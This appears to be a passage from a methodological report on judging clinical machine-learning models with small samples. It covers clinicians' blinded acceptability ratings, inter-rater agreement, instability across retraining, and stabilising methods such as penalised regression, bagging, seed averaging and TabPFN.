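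Recent studies have begun to apply this guidance. *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* (October 2025) planned to test its fainting model on about 8,000 people, with at least 400 events among them. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* (September 2026) had only 85 events at the second hospital and describes the test there as supportive evidence, not as grounds for using the model.

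Arifin and Yaacob (2025), in *Sample size determination for machine learning in medical research*, advise working out the size of the test group first and the training group afterwards. If a hospital has 300 patient records and a fifth of its patients are sick, a test group would need 500 patients to include 100 sick ones, more than the hospital has. Cross-validation would let all 300 patients serve as test cases, but only 60 of them would be sick.

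### Reading a good result from a small group

If a single model, chosen in advance, classifies 119 of 125 patients correctly in an untouched test group, that is good evidence that it is right for roughly 90% or more of the patients it was built for. Whether that accuracy is useful depends on how often one would be right by calling every patient healthy. If 20% of patients are sick, that rule is right 80% of the time, far below the model's likely accuracy, so the model has clearly learned something. If 6% are sick, the rule is right 94% of the time, and the result can't show that the model does better.

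A small test group can show that a model is bad more easily than it can show that a model is good. The Kawasaki model found 8 of 19 affected children. Even at the top of its Wilson interval, 64%, it would miss more than a third of affected children, so 19 patients are enough to reject it as a screening test at that threshold. If it had found all 19, the interval would still have extended down to 83%.

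All these intervals describe how well one trained model would perform on new patients of the same kind. They don't cover how its performance might change if the hospital retrained it.

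## Clinicians' verdicts on whether the outputs are acceptable

Calculating accuracy and AUC requires a right answer for every patient, but a prescription often has no single right answer. Two competent doctors may choose different blood pressure medicines for the same person, so scoring a model by how closely it matches one doctor's list is too strict. Patient outcomes would be a better test, but it can take years to learn whether a medicine prevented a heart attack. Researchers therefore often ask clinicians to judge whether each of a model's outputs is acceptable, as the Sahara researchers did with a single doctor.

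People may take such a verdict as support for four different claims, each of which needs its own comparison.

| Claim | What a study has to compare | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with the original doctor | The model's list and the list on file | The original doctor chose badly |
| Other doctors find the list acceptable | Verdicts from doctors who did not treat the patient | The doctors share a mistaken habit |
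| The list is correct | The list and a written guideline, item by item | The guideline may not suit this patient |
| Patients benefit | Outcomes of patients assigned at random to the model or to usual care | The benefit may not last or carry over to other hospitals |

Clinicians can accept a model's advice as medically sound and still doubt it for other reasons. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes* (October 2026), 12 general practitioners and 12 diabetes specialists judged cases in which a model's treatment advice departed from the guidelines. In one group of cases, the advice was to replace one class of diabetes medicine with another. General practitioners doubted it because of the cost and possible side effects, although some accepted that it was medically sound.

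### MYCIN's prescriptions among nine others

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, chose antibiotics by applying rules written by experts. Unlike a neural network, it didn't learn from a sample of patients, so training could not make its advice unstable.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all 100 prescriptions, which were in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer program.

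For each case, the judges wrote their own recommendation. They then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable and shows six of the ten prescribers.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases accepted by at least five of eight judges | Cases with a treatable infection left uncovered |
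|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The judges accepted MYCIN's prescriptions 65% of the time, a strong result given that they accepted only 55.5% of the faculty specialists' prescriptions on average. However, MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, which is evidence that it was about as acceptable as the specialists but not that it was better. A majority of the judges accepted its choice in seven of ten cases (95% interval 40% to 89%).

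The prescribers also ranked differently on acceptability than on effectiveness. The highest-rated faculty specialist missed a treatable infection in one case, while the lowest-rated one missed none. The patients' own doctors covered every infection by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, but one drug or none would have been enough in six of them.

### Radiotherapy plans in simulation and in real care

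A radiotherapy plan sets the angles and strengths of the beams so that the tumour receives enough radiation and nearby organs receive little. Many plans can be reasonable for the same patient, so researchers often ask clinicians to judge them. McIntosh and colleagues at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto trained a random forest to plan radiotherapy for prostate cancer. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, they compared its plans with human plans for 50 past patients and then for 50 who were about to be treated. The treating physicians judged both plans without knowing which was which.

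*AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?* (Bassett, 2021) reports that physicians found 89 of 100 machine plans acceptable. The share was 92% in simulated cases, which used past patients, and 86% in real ones, a difference of three plans that could easily be due to chance. But physicians chose the machine's plan over the alternative in 83% of the simulated cases and only 61% of the real ones, and a drop that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.02).

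The Toronto team could not fully explain the drop. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* takes it as evidence that a simulation may not show what doctors will accept when a patient is at risk. The two groups of patients also differed, which may account for part of the drop. It occurred even though the source was hidden, so blinding alone is not enough to make simulated verdicts match real ones.

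Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, tested an automated system on 22 consecutive patients in Heidelberg. The system drew the target and planned the beams in about 9 minutes, compared with 87 minutes for the usual process. Oncologists who had not drawn the original targets then rated both plans blind.

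| Study | Patients | Machine plans acceptable | Machine plan chosen over human plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, simulation | 50 | 92% | 83% |
| Toronto, real care | 50 | 86% | 61% |
| Heidelberg, real care | 22 | 86% (19 plans) | 18% (4 plans) |

In Heidelberg, the oncologists chose the conventional plan for 11 patients, called the two plans equivalent for six and rejected both for one. They preferred the conventional plans mainly because the automated targets were smaller (a median of 54 cubic centimetres, compared with 68). Two systems with the same acceptance rate can therefore perform very differently when compared with a good alternative. With 22 patients, the interval for the 86% runs from 67% to 95%.

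Preferences also vary between doctors. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, four oncologists found 90–95% of the machine plans acceptable, but two of them almost never preferred these to manual plans, while the other two often did. A different panel could have reversed the result of the comparison even with the same model.

### Insulin doses

Insulin dosing can be checked more closely than most prescribing because blood sugar responds within hours. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built a program from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a program to choose actions that lead to good outcomes, here blood sugar in the target range, instead of only copying past decisions.

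On 226 doses for 40 patients, the program differed from an expert panel's doses by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. At another hospital, three experts then compared the program's plans with those of the treating physicians and chose the program's in 64.2% of cases. When they judged the same cases again at least two weeks later, they chose the program's in 65.8%. These percentages match 77 and 79 out of 120 judgements, three for each of 40 plans. The experts may still have changed some of their individual choices, since changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the totals.

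At the bedside, endocrinologists at first found about 70% of 40 plans acceptable and adopted a smaller share. In a second review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5%. Wang and colleagues interpret this increase as growing trust. If so, doctors' verdicts depend partly on how long they have worked with the program. In a final trial, 16 patients followed the program's advice for five days, and their average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/l. But the trial had no comparison group, and ordinary hospital care might also have lowered it.

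In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025), two senior intensive care doctors rated doses for 20 patients without knowing whether each dose came from the reinforcement learning program, one of two endocrinologists or one of six other clinicians. They judged the program's doses about as safe, effective and acceptable as the clinicians' doses, or better.

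One program adjusts the settings of insulin pumps. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes an evaluation by Nimri and colleagues, who found that the program agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with each other. The evaluation did not show whether patients would do as well on the program's advice as on physicians' advice. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* describes a six-month randomised trial of 122 people, which found that patients did as well, as measured by how long their blood sugar stayed in the target range.

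The second program advises on insulin injections for hospital patients. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a 2025 trial, randomly assigned 149 adults to the program's advice or to dosing by senior physicians. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target blood sugar range with the program and 73.6% with the physicians. The interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the trial showed that the program was not much worse than the physicians, but not that it was better. The trial used five days of blood sugar readings, which are only a stand-in for long-term health.

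### Blinded ratings of diagnoses, test orders and drug advice

*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) is the study of clinicians' verdicts closest to the Sahara experiment, but it is much larger. The team trained a neural network on 508,524 primary care visits to reproduce clinicians' decisions, with a separate output for each of 669 diagnoses and 1,000 orders, such as blood tests. Ten clinicians reviewed 799 other visits. For each visit they saw one list of diagnoses and orders, without knowing whether it came from the general network, a version adjusted to clinicians whom colleagues had nominated as skilled, or the clinician who had seen the patient. They marked every item they disagreed with and added any that were missing.

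Streiffer and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of up to one disagreement per visit would count as equivalence. For diagnoses, the general network had about 0.3 more disagreements per visit than the real clinicians (90% interval 0.1 to 0.5), which met this criterion. For orders, it had 1.3 more (1.0 to 1.6), which did not. Counting disagreements avoids having to decide how many errors make a whole list unacceptable, but it gives a missing cancer diagnosis the same weight as an unneeded cholesterol test.

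The diagnosis result may be less impressive than it sounds. Older patients often have the same long-term illnesses from one visit to the next, and the network received their earlier diagnoses as inputs. Without those earlier diagnoses, its AUC averaged over all diagnoses fell from 0.896 to 0.651.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from a drug information centre in Hannover with those of ChatGPT 3.5, a chatbot now several generations old, on 70 questions that clinicians had sent to the centre. Three doctors preferred the centre's answer for 97% to 100% of the questions. They found factual errors in 33% to 56% of the chatbot's answers and 6% to 17% of the centre's. One chatbot answer described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative.

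### Judges who wrote the labels

A model that learns from one doctor's prescriptions copies that doctor's habits, so the same doctor is likely to approve of its lists. The MYCIN study shows how strongly a judge's own practice can affect a verdict. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four of the eight judges had also chosen penicillin, while the other four had added a second antibiotic, and all four of them rejected MYCIN's choice. If one of the judges who rejected it had written the training labels, that judge's verdict would probably have been different.

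Doctors do not always prefer their own work in blinded comparisons. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, physicians made radiotherapy plans for ten prostate patients and later compared them, blinded, with the plans from normal clinical practice. The physician who made the plan preferred it for two patients and the clinical plan for six. An uninvolved physician preferred the physician-made plan for five and the clinical plan for three. Ten patients are too few to measure the bias, but the results show that the choice of judge can change which method is preferred.

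The judges should be clinicians who neither treated the patients nor supplied any labels, preferably from another hospital, because colleagues tend to share habits. Yu and colleagues recruited judges from outside Stanford for this reason, and Neugebauer and colleagues excluded the oncologists who had drawn the targets. The doctors who supplied the labels can still take part as prescribers, with the outside judges rating their lists alongside the model's.

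### Knowing which answer is the machine's

In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, psychiatrists rated depression treatment recommendations labelled as coming from either another psychiatrist or an AI. The average rating was 2.73 with the psychiatrist label and 2.44 with the AI label. Correct recommendations averaged 3.37 and incorrect ones 1.80, a difference about five times as large, so the label mattered less than the content. But a small shift can change many yes-or-no verdicts when outputs are close to the borderline. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and half of them are high enough to count as "acceptable", raising every rating by 0.29, the difference between the two labels, would increase the acceptance rate to 61%.

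Researchers can't simply correct for this effect, because its direction varies. In *Do as AI say*, human experts wrote all the advice on a set of chest X-rays, but some of it was labelled as AI advice. Radiologists rated the advice lower with that label, while physicians with less experience of X-rays did not. By contrast, physicians in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* rated AI advice above human advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians could not tell AI advice from expert advice, but they gave higher ratings to whatever they believed an expert had written.

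Raters can sometimes recognize a chatbot's answers even without labels. Krichevsky and colleagues deleted revealing phrases and put the answers in random order, but the three raters still identified the chatbot's answers 98.6% to 100% of the time. They may have recognized the answers by their length, as the chatbot's had a median of 186 words and the physicians' 77. The raters also co-wrote the study. The factual errors suggest that the physicians' answers were better, but the raters' near-unanimous preference may exaggerate the difference.

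In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians first rated 75 unedited chatbot answers, knowing their source. They then rated 75 other chatbot answers without knowing the source, mixed with 25 human answers in the same layout, length and style. The chatbot answers had a median rating of 4.0 out of 5 both times. This doesn't prove that knowing the source had no effect, because the physicians had questioned the chatbots themselves in the first stage and the two stages used different medical questions. The physicians' satisfaction was also unrelated to whether the cited literature was accurate or relevant, so a good rating shouldn't be taken as proof that an answer is correct.

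A list of medicines is easier to disguise than a written answer because it has no prose style, though an odd combination or an unusually long list could still reveal the source. Researchers should print all lists in the same format and order, and ask the raters at the end to guess which lists came from the model. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

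A doctor may find reasons to accept a finished list even if they would have chosen something else from the patient's record alone. In *Do as AI say*, physicians made significantly less accurate diagnoses after they saw wrong advice, whether the label named an AI or a human, so blinding doctors to the source of the advice does not remove this effect.

Having clinicians record their own decision before they see the program's can keep its output from influencing their verdict. The MYCIN judges wrote their own prescription for each case before they rated anyone else's. This may be one reason they accepted only about half of the faculty specialists' choices, although the difficulty of the cases was probably more important. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses without help, then again after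 seeing the program's dose, and again after seeing its explanations. The change from the first dose to the second measures how much the program influenced each clinician, and an expert panel's reference dose shows whether the change was in the right direction.

### Vague scales

Raters also disagree when they have to decide for themselves what a question means. Krichevsky and colleagues measured agreement among their three raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

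| Question | Type of answer | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | one of two | 0.943 |
| How good is the information? | 1 to 5 | 0.789 |
| Does the answer contain a factual error? | yes or no | 0.486 |
| How good is the language? | 1 to 5 | −0.160 |

The low figure for language probably reflects the raters' different standards. The most experienced rater gave the chatbot's language a median of 3, and another gave it a 5. Even a yes-or-no question about factual errors, which sounds more objective, is reliable only if the raters agree on what counts as a yes. Some of them also counted missing information as an error.

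It helps to define each rating in advance. Neugebauer and colleagues defined "acceptable" as a plan that a doctor could approve for treatment despite wanting minor changes, and "unacceptable" as one that could harm the outcome. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* describes a 2025 evaluation that defined the points on its scales in writing and also asked whether an answer needed editing before a doctor could use it.

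For lists of medicines, questions about individual items may work better than one verdict on the whole list. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, seven critical care clinicians counted medication errors, separately counted life-threatening ones, and recorded which of the recommended medicines they would continue. In the Sahara data, the radial basis function network's list for patient B has 17 medicines. Asking whether that list is satisfactory gives one ambiguous answer, while asking about each medicine would show which ones a doctor would stop.

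### Agreement beyond chance

When doctors accept most outputs, they will agree often even if their verdicts are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which two doctors agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one accepts. Suppose two doctors judge the same 200 prescriptions. Each accepts 90%, and they agree on 85%.

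| | Doctor B accepts | Doctor B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A accepts | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Doctor A rejects | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

By chance, both doctors would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the prescriptions and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. If each doctor had accepted half the prescriptions and they had still agreed on 85%, $p_e$ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.70.

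When rejections are this rare, a handful of disagreements can lower kappa sharply, so a kappa of 0.17 doesn't mean that the doctors are careless. But they hardly agree on which prescriptions are bad, which the 90% acceptance rate doesn't show. Of the 35 prescriptions that at least one doctor rejected, both rejected only five. The acceptance rate would be 82.5% if the hospital required approval from both doctors, and 97.5% if one were enough. Studies should therefore report the full table as well as kappa.

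### Five doctors and 20 cases

If five doctors each judge the same 20 cases, the study has 100 verdicts, but they are not 100 independent results. An easy case tends to get five approvals, and a strict doctor rejects more cases than a lenient one. If the acceptance rate is 80%, the variance of a single verdict is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The squared standard error of the overall rate is then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{20} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{doctor}}}{5} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{100}$$

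where the three variances add up to 0.16. Suppose differences between cases make up 40% of it, differences between doctors 10%, and everything else 50%. The standard error is then 8.5 percentage points, instead of the 4 points that 100 independent verdicts would give. The 95% range is therefore about 63% to 97%, not 72% to 88%, and the 100 verdicts are worth about 22 independent ones.

| Design | Verdicts | Standard error, in points | Equivalent independent verdicts |
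|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doctors, the same 20 cases | 100 | 8.5 | 22 |
| 10 doctors, the same 20 cases | 200 | 7.2 | 31 |
| 5 doctors, 20 different cases each | 100 | 6.8 | 34 |
| 10 doctors, 10 different cases each | 100 | 5.5 | 53 |

Spreading the same number of verdicts over more doctors and cases helps more than doubling the number of verdicts on 20 cases. Streiffer and colleagues did this by giving each of ten clinicians a separate set of about 80 visits. However, nobody can calculate kappa when only one doctor judges each case. A study can get most of both benefits by having the doctors share some cases.

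Asking more questions about each case adds even less. *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models* describes a 2026 evaluation in which five endocrinologists each scored the same 300 recommendations on six scales, so all 9,000 scores came from only five doctors.

Yu and colleagues' significance test has a related weakness. Judging by its degrees of freedom, it compared 80 totals, one for each combination of prescriber and judge. It therefore allowed for differences between judges, but not for the possibility that MYCIN would have done worse on another ten cases. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their study's main limitation.

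### One verdict and many retrained models

A doctor's verdict applies only to the outputs the doctor saw. Suppose a model produces one list for each of 20 patients, and a doctor accepts 18 of them. The hospital then retrains the model, and the new version gives the same list for 12 patients and a different one for the other eight. Based on the first review alone, the new version's acceptance rate could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. It would be 50% if both rejected lists stayed the same and the doctor rejected all eight new ones, and 100% if both rejected lists changed and the doctor accepted all eight new ones.

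Desman and colleagues trained 200 versions of their insulin program because results varied from one training run to the next. They kept the version with the best estimated performance on their internal test patients. The raters saw only that version, so their ratings do not show whether the other 199 would have been acceptable. Half of the 20 patients in the human evaluation came from the same internal test set, which may have made the chosen version look better than it was. Compared with the treating clinicians' doses, its doses were closer to the endocrinologists' by 1.07 units for the internal patients but by only 0.34 units for patients from other hospitals.

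A hospital could instead show the raters what several versions produce:

1. The developer repeats the whole development process perhaps 20 times, with a new bootstrap sample and random seed each time.
2. For each of 20 patients who are not in any training sample, the developer collects the different lists that the versions produce and removes duplicates.
3. The developer adds the original doctor's list and one from a second doctor, then puts all the lists in the same format and in random order.
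4. Doctors from another hospital write their own prescription for each patient, then judge every list without knowing where it came from.
5. The developer weights each verdict by the number of versions that produced that list.

For one patient, the result might look like this.

| Model's list | Versions that produce it, of 20 | Doctors who accept it, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
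| C | 3 | 0 |

The average acceptance for this patient is (11 × 5 + 6 × 3 + 3 × 0) / 100, or 73%. A study of a single version would have recorded 100%, 60% or 0%, depending on which version the hospital had kept. If the doctors accepted all three lists, the instability would matter much less, because the patient would get a reasonable prescription from every version.

The workload would be manageable. With three different lists from the model and two from doctors for each patient, each rater would judge 100 lists for 20 patients, the same number of lists as each MYCIN judge. If the versions produced far more lists, the developer could show raters a random sample.

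*Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, a 2026 study of cancer treatment, tried part of this approach by giving the chatbot each case three times on the same day and checking whether its core recommendations were identical. Those repeats measured the randomness in one trained model's answers. Retraining a hospital's model on new bootstrap samples would also measure how much its advice depends on which patients were in the training data.

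## Methods that make small-sample results steadier

If doctors accept a model's output from some training runs and reject it from others, the hospital can try to make the runs produce the same output. Each available method reduces the variation from only some sources.

| Method | Variation it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler or more heavily penalised model | Which patients were in the training sample | Can miss real patterns |
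| Settings fixed in advance | Tuning | The settings may not suit the data |
| Averaging over random seeds | Starting weights and batch order | Leaves sampling variation in place |
| Bagging (averaging over resampled patients) | Sudden jumps after small changes in the sample | Every resample comes from the same patients |
| Model pretrained on artificial tables | The hospital's own training runs and tuning | Sampling variation remains, and new versions change the answers |
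| Pooling data across hospitals | Which patients were in the training sample | Hospitals differ |
| Declining to predict | None, but it withholds the least stable outputs | Some patients get no answer |

### Simpler and more heavily penalised models

A model with fewer weights has less room to follow accidents of the sample, and a penalty limits the weights it has. In ridge regression, a logistic regression with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum\beta^2$, the effect on a single standardised predictor is approximately

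$$\hat\beta_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{I}{I + \lambda}\,\hat\beta \qquad \text{with} \qquad I \approx n\,p(1-p)$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the unpenalised weight, $n$ the number of patients and $p$ the share with the outcome. With 250 patients and an outcome in 20% of them, $I$ is 40 and the unpenalised weight has a standard error of 0.16. A penalty of $\lambda = 20$ multiplies the weight by two thirds and lowers its standard error to 0.11.

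A heavy penalty makes the estimated weight steadier but biases it toward zero. If the true weight is 0.2, the typical total error falls from 0.16 to 0.12 because the gain in steadiness outweighs the bias. If the true weight is 0.6, the error rises to 0.23. A heavy penalty therefore helps when most predictors have weak effects and hurts when a few have strong ones.

Early tests of penalised regression on small samples were encouraging. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* ran simulations based on data from 128 patients with penile cancer, 25 of whom had the outcome, and used nine predictors. Every shrinkage method gave better calibration than unpenalised regression, and ridge regression and the elastic net were among the best. Dropping weak predictors one at a time, a popular way to simplify a model, led to about as much overfitting as keeping them all.

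Those are average results, and a hospital has only one sample. In their simulation with ten irrelevant predictors, Riley and Collins found that a lasso penalty reduced the average gap between predicted and true risks but made that gap vary more from sample to sample. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, simulated 500 datasets at each of ten sizes from 100 to 1,000 patients, with five real predictors and 15 irrelevant ones. At the smallest sizes, some methods gave calibration slopes from about 0 to 5, where 1 is ideal. With large samples, the slopes were mostly between about 0.8 and 1.2. Penalties are therefore least reliable with small samples, where developers need them most, and Pavlou and colleagues advise against using shrinkage to justify a smaller sample.

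Logistic regression often matches neural networks and support vector machines when the predictors are few and informative, as it did in the thrombosis comparison by Yusufujiang and colleagues. In *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on eight datasets from one Chinese hospital, using five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. On the second dataset, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.785 and the best model 0.786. On the first, logistic regression had 0.831 and the best model 0.887, so regression does worse when the data contain patterns it can't represent. But most of the neural networks designed for tabular data did worse than regression, and TabNet had an AUC of 0.350 on the first dataset, well below random guessing.

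Tree models have been the strongest rivals to regression on datasets with more patients and features. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, ran 12 conventional methods on 12 clinical tasks with 788 to 139,528 patients. Of these 12 methods, tree-based ones came first on every task, ahead of logistic regression, the support vector machine and the ordinary neural network.

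### Fixing the settings in advance

Much of the trouble with penalties comes from choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation. Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *To tune or not to tune*, show this with two artificial datasets of 100 patients that differ in one patient's outcome. In both, nine of the 80 patients with a certain finding have the outcome. Of the 20 without it, none has the outcome in the first dataset and one does in the second.

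Cross-validation chose the weakest penalty on the grid, 0.000001, for the first dataset and the strongest, 100, for the second. In the first, a model without a penalty correctly predicts a risk of zero for all 20 patients without the finding, so any shrinkage adds error. In the second, when cross-validation leaves out the one patient with the outcome, the model predicts a risk of zero for that patient. This mistake accounts for most of the error score, and only shrinking the finding's weight almost to zero reduces it.

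| | Weight in the first dataset | Weight in the second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty chosen by cross-validation | no usable estimate | 0.06 |
| Penalty fixed at $\lambda = 2$ | 1.54 | 0.65 |

The true weight was 1. With the tuned penalty, the second model predicts a risk of about 10% for every patient. With the fixed penalty, it predicts about 11% for patients with the finding and 6% for those without.

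A penalty of 2 amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, a 95% chance that a one-standard-deviation change in a predictor multiplies the odds of the outcome by between 1/4 and 4. In Šinkovec and colleagues' main simulations, with 100 to 500 patients, the tuned penalties varied widely and were mostly negatively correlated with the best ones, so samples that needed more shrinkage tended to get less. The fixed penalty gave steadier weights than tuning, and better predictions when every predictor was relevant and the effects were strong.

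The method did worse when the researchers added irrelevant predictors, because its mild fixed penalty can't remove them. They advise using medical knowledge to drop such predictors before fitting. A scheme like the Sahara hospital's, with 160 inputs including a serial number, would need that step.

A support vector machine's $C$ plays the role of $1/\lambda$, so scikit-learn's default of $C = 1$ is a penalty of similar size to the fixed one above, at least with a linear kernel and z-scored features. The default penalty for scikit-learn's neural network is 0.0001, about 20,000 times weaker than the fixed penalty of 2. A network's weights work differently from a regression's, so 2 isn't necessarily the right value for a network, but the default provides almost no protection against overfitting.

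Developers who prefer to tune hyperparameters can make the chosen values less dependent on one random split. Riley and colleagues ran cross-validation on each of 200 bootstrap samples and used the median of the resulting penalties. The penalty for ridge regression varied less than with a single cross-validation, although all 200 samples came from the same patients.

### Averaging over random seeds

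Suppose a hospital trains $M$ models and gives each patient the average of their predicted risks. If one model's prediction for that patient has variance $\sigma^2$, and the predictions of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the average contains $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, all divided by $M^2$. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat p_m\right) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}$$

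Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. If the models use the same training patients and differ only in the seed, $\rho\sigma^2$ is the variation that comes from the sample, and averaging them can't reduce it.

If the interval widths reported by Miller and Blume scale with standard deviations, the random seed accounted for roughly 8% of the variance in their simulation with 500 training patients. Then $\rho$ is about 0.92, and averaging ten networks narrows the range of a patient's predicted risk by about 4%. With 5,000 patients, the seed accounted for about 36% of the variance, so averaging ten networks would narrow the range by about 18%.

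Averaging does solve the narrower problem of a model that changes when the hospital retrains it on the same records. When the two-layer network was trained on 500 patients, its predictions for patients with a true risk just under one half varied by 0.137 from seed to seed. The average of ten networks would vary by about 0.043. Reducing the variation below 0.02 would take 47 networks.

Decisions near the threshold need more networks to become stable. If a patient's risk, averaged over all possible seeds, is 0.51, a single network from that simulation would put the patient below a threshold of 0.5 about 39% of the time, an average of ten networks 18% of the time, and an average of 100 almost never. But even the average of 100 could easily have been 0.4 if the networks had been trained on another sample of 500 patients.

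Shaikhina's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Machine learning with limited information*, reports that repeated training runs overcame the volatility that small samples cause in neural networks and decision trees, using clinical datasets with fewer than ten records per predictor. By the formula, repeated runs on the same patients can remove only the instability caused by randomness in training. Reducing the rest requires different patients or a model that depends less on each patient.

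### Bagging

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains several models, each on its own bootstrap sample, and averages their predictions. Leo Breiman introduced it in 1996 for methods whose output changes a lot when the data change slightly.

For example, a developer might keep a predictor only if its estimated weight is at least 2 standard errors from zero. If the standard error is 1, the model drops the predictor at an estimate of 1.99 and uses the full weight at 2.01, so one patient can determine whether the model uses the predictor. Across bootstrap samples, the estimate varies around its original value with a standard error of about 1, so some bootstrap models keep the predictor and others drop it. The average weight across these models is about 1.39 when the original estimate is 1.99 and about 1.41 when it is 2.01, so averaging almost removes the jump.

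Bagging helps much less with methods that lack such jumps. Averaging an ordinary logistic regression with fixed predictors over bootstrap samples gives nearly the original regression, much as the average of many bootstrap means is close to the original mean. A support vector machine with fixed settings is probably closer to regression in this respect, but retuning $C$ and $\gamma$ on each sample introduces jumps that bagging can smooth.

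A random forest can be unstable even though it bags many decision trees. The forest that Riley and Collins trained on heart attack patients was as steady as a lasso regression only when they limited the depth of its trees. When the trees are fully grown, a patient's prediction depends on a handful of nearest neighbours, even if the forest averages hundreds of trees. Bagging works better when the individual models are already fairly steady.

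The bootstrap samples also share the original sample's chance patterns. If 30 of a hospital's 300 patients have low blood pressure and 13 of them died when nine would be typical, the bootstrap samples will contain about 13 such deaths on average. A finding that only one patient has is missing from the training data of about 37% of the models, so the bagged model gives it a smaller weight than a single model would. That is usually an improvement, since one patient is poor evidence, but it could make the model miss a sign that doctors already know is dangerous.

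Measuring the stability of a bagged model takes a lot of computation, because the developer must repeat the bagging in every bootstrap sample. With 100 models in the bag and 200 bootstrap samples, that is 20,000 training runs, each with its own tuning if the method needs it.

### Models pretrained on artificial tables

Tabular foundation models avoid training on the hospital's data altogether. The best known is TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs. It works in three steps:

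1. The developers generate millions of artificial tables. For each one, a program draws a random formula that links the features to the label, then draws rows from it.
2. They hide the labels of some rows in each table and train one large neural network to predict them from the remaining rows. The network's weights must work for all the tables, so it learns a general way to infer labels from examples.
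3. A hospital gives the finished network its own table of, say, 250 labelled patients, together with an unlabelled new patient. The network compares the rows and returns a probability in one pass, without changing its weights.

In step 2, the lowest possible loss comes from predicting

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, f)\; p(f \mid D)\; df$$

where $D$ is the table of labelled patients, $x$ the new patient and $f$ a formula that could have produced the table. This is an average over all such formulas, weighted by how well each fits the data, and the network learns to approximate it. An ordinary neural network picks a single formula, and its random start partly determines which one. A hospital that uses TabPFN has no starting weights to draw and, with the default settings, nothing to tune. The training patients still determine $D$, so a different sample still changes the prediction.

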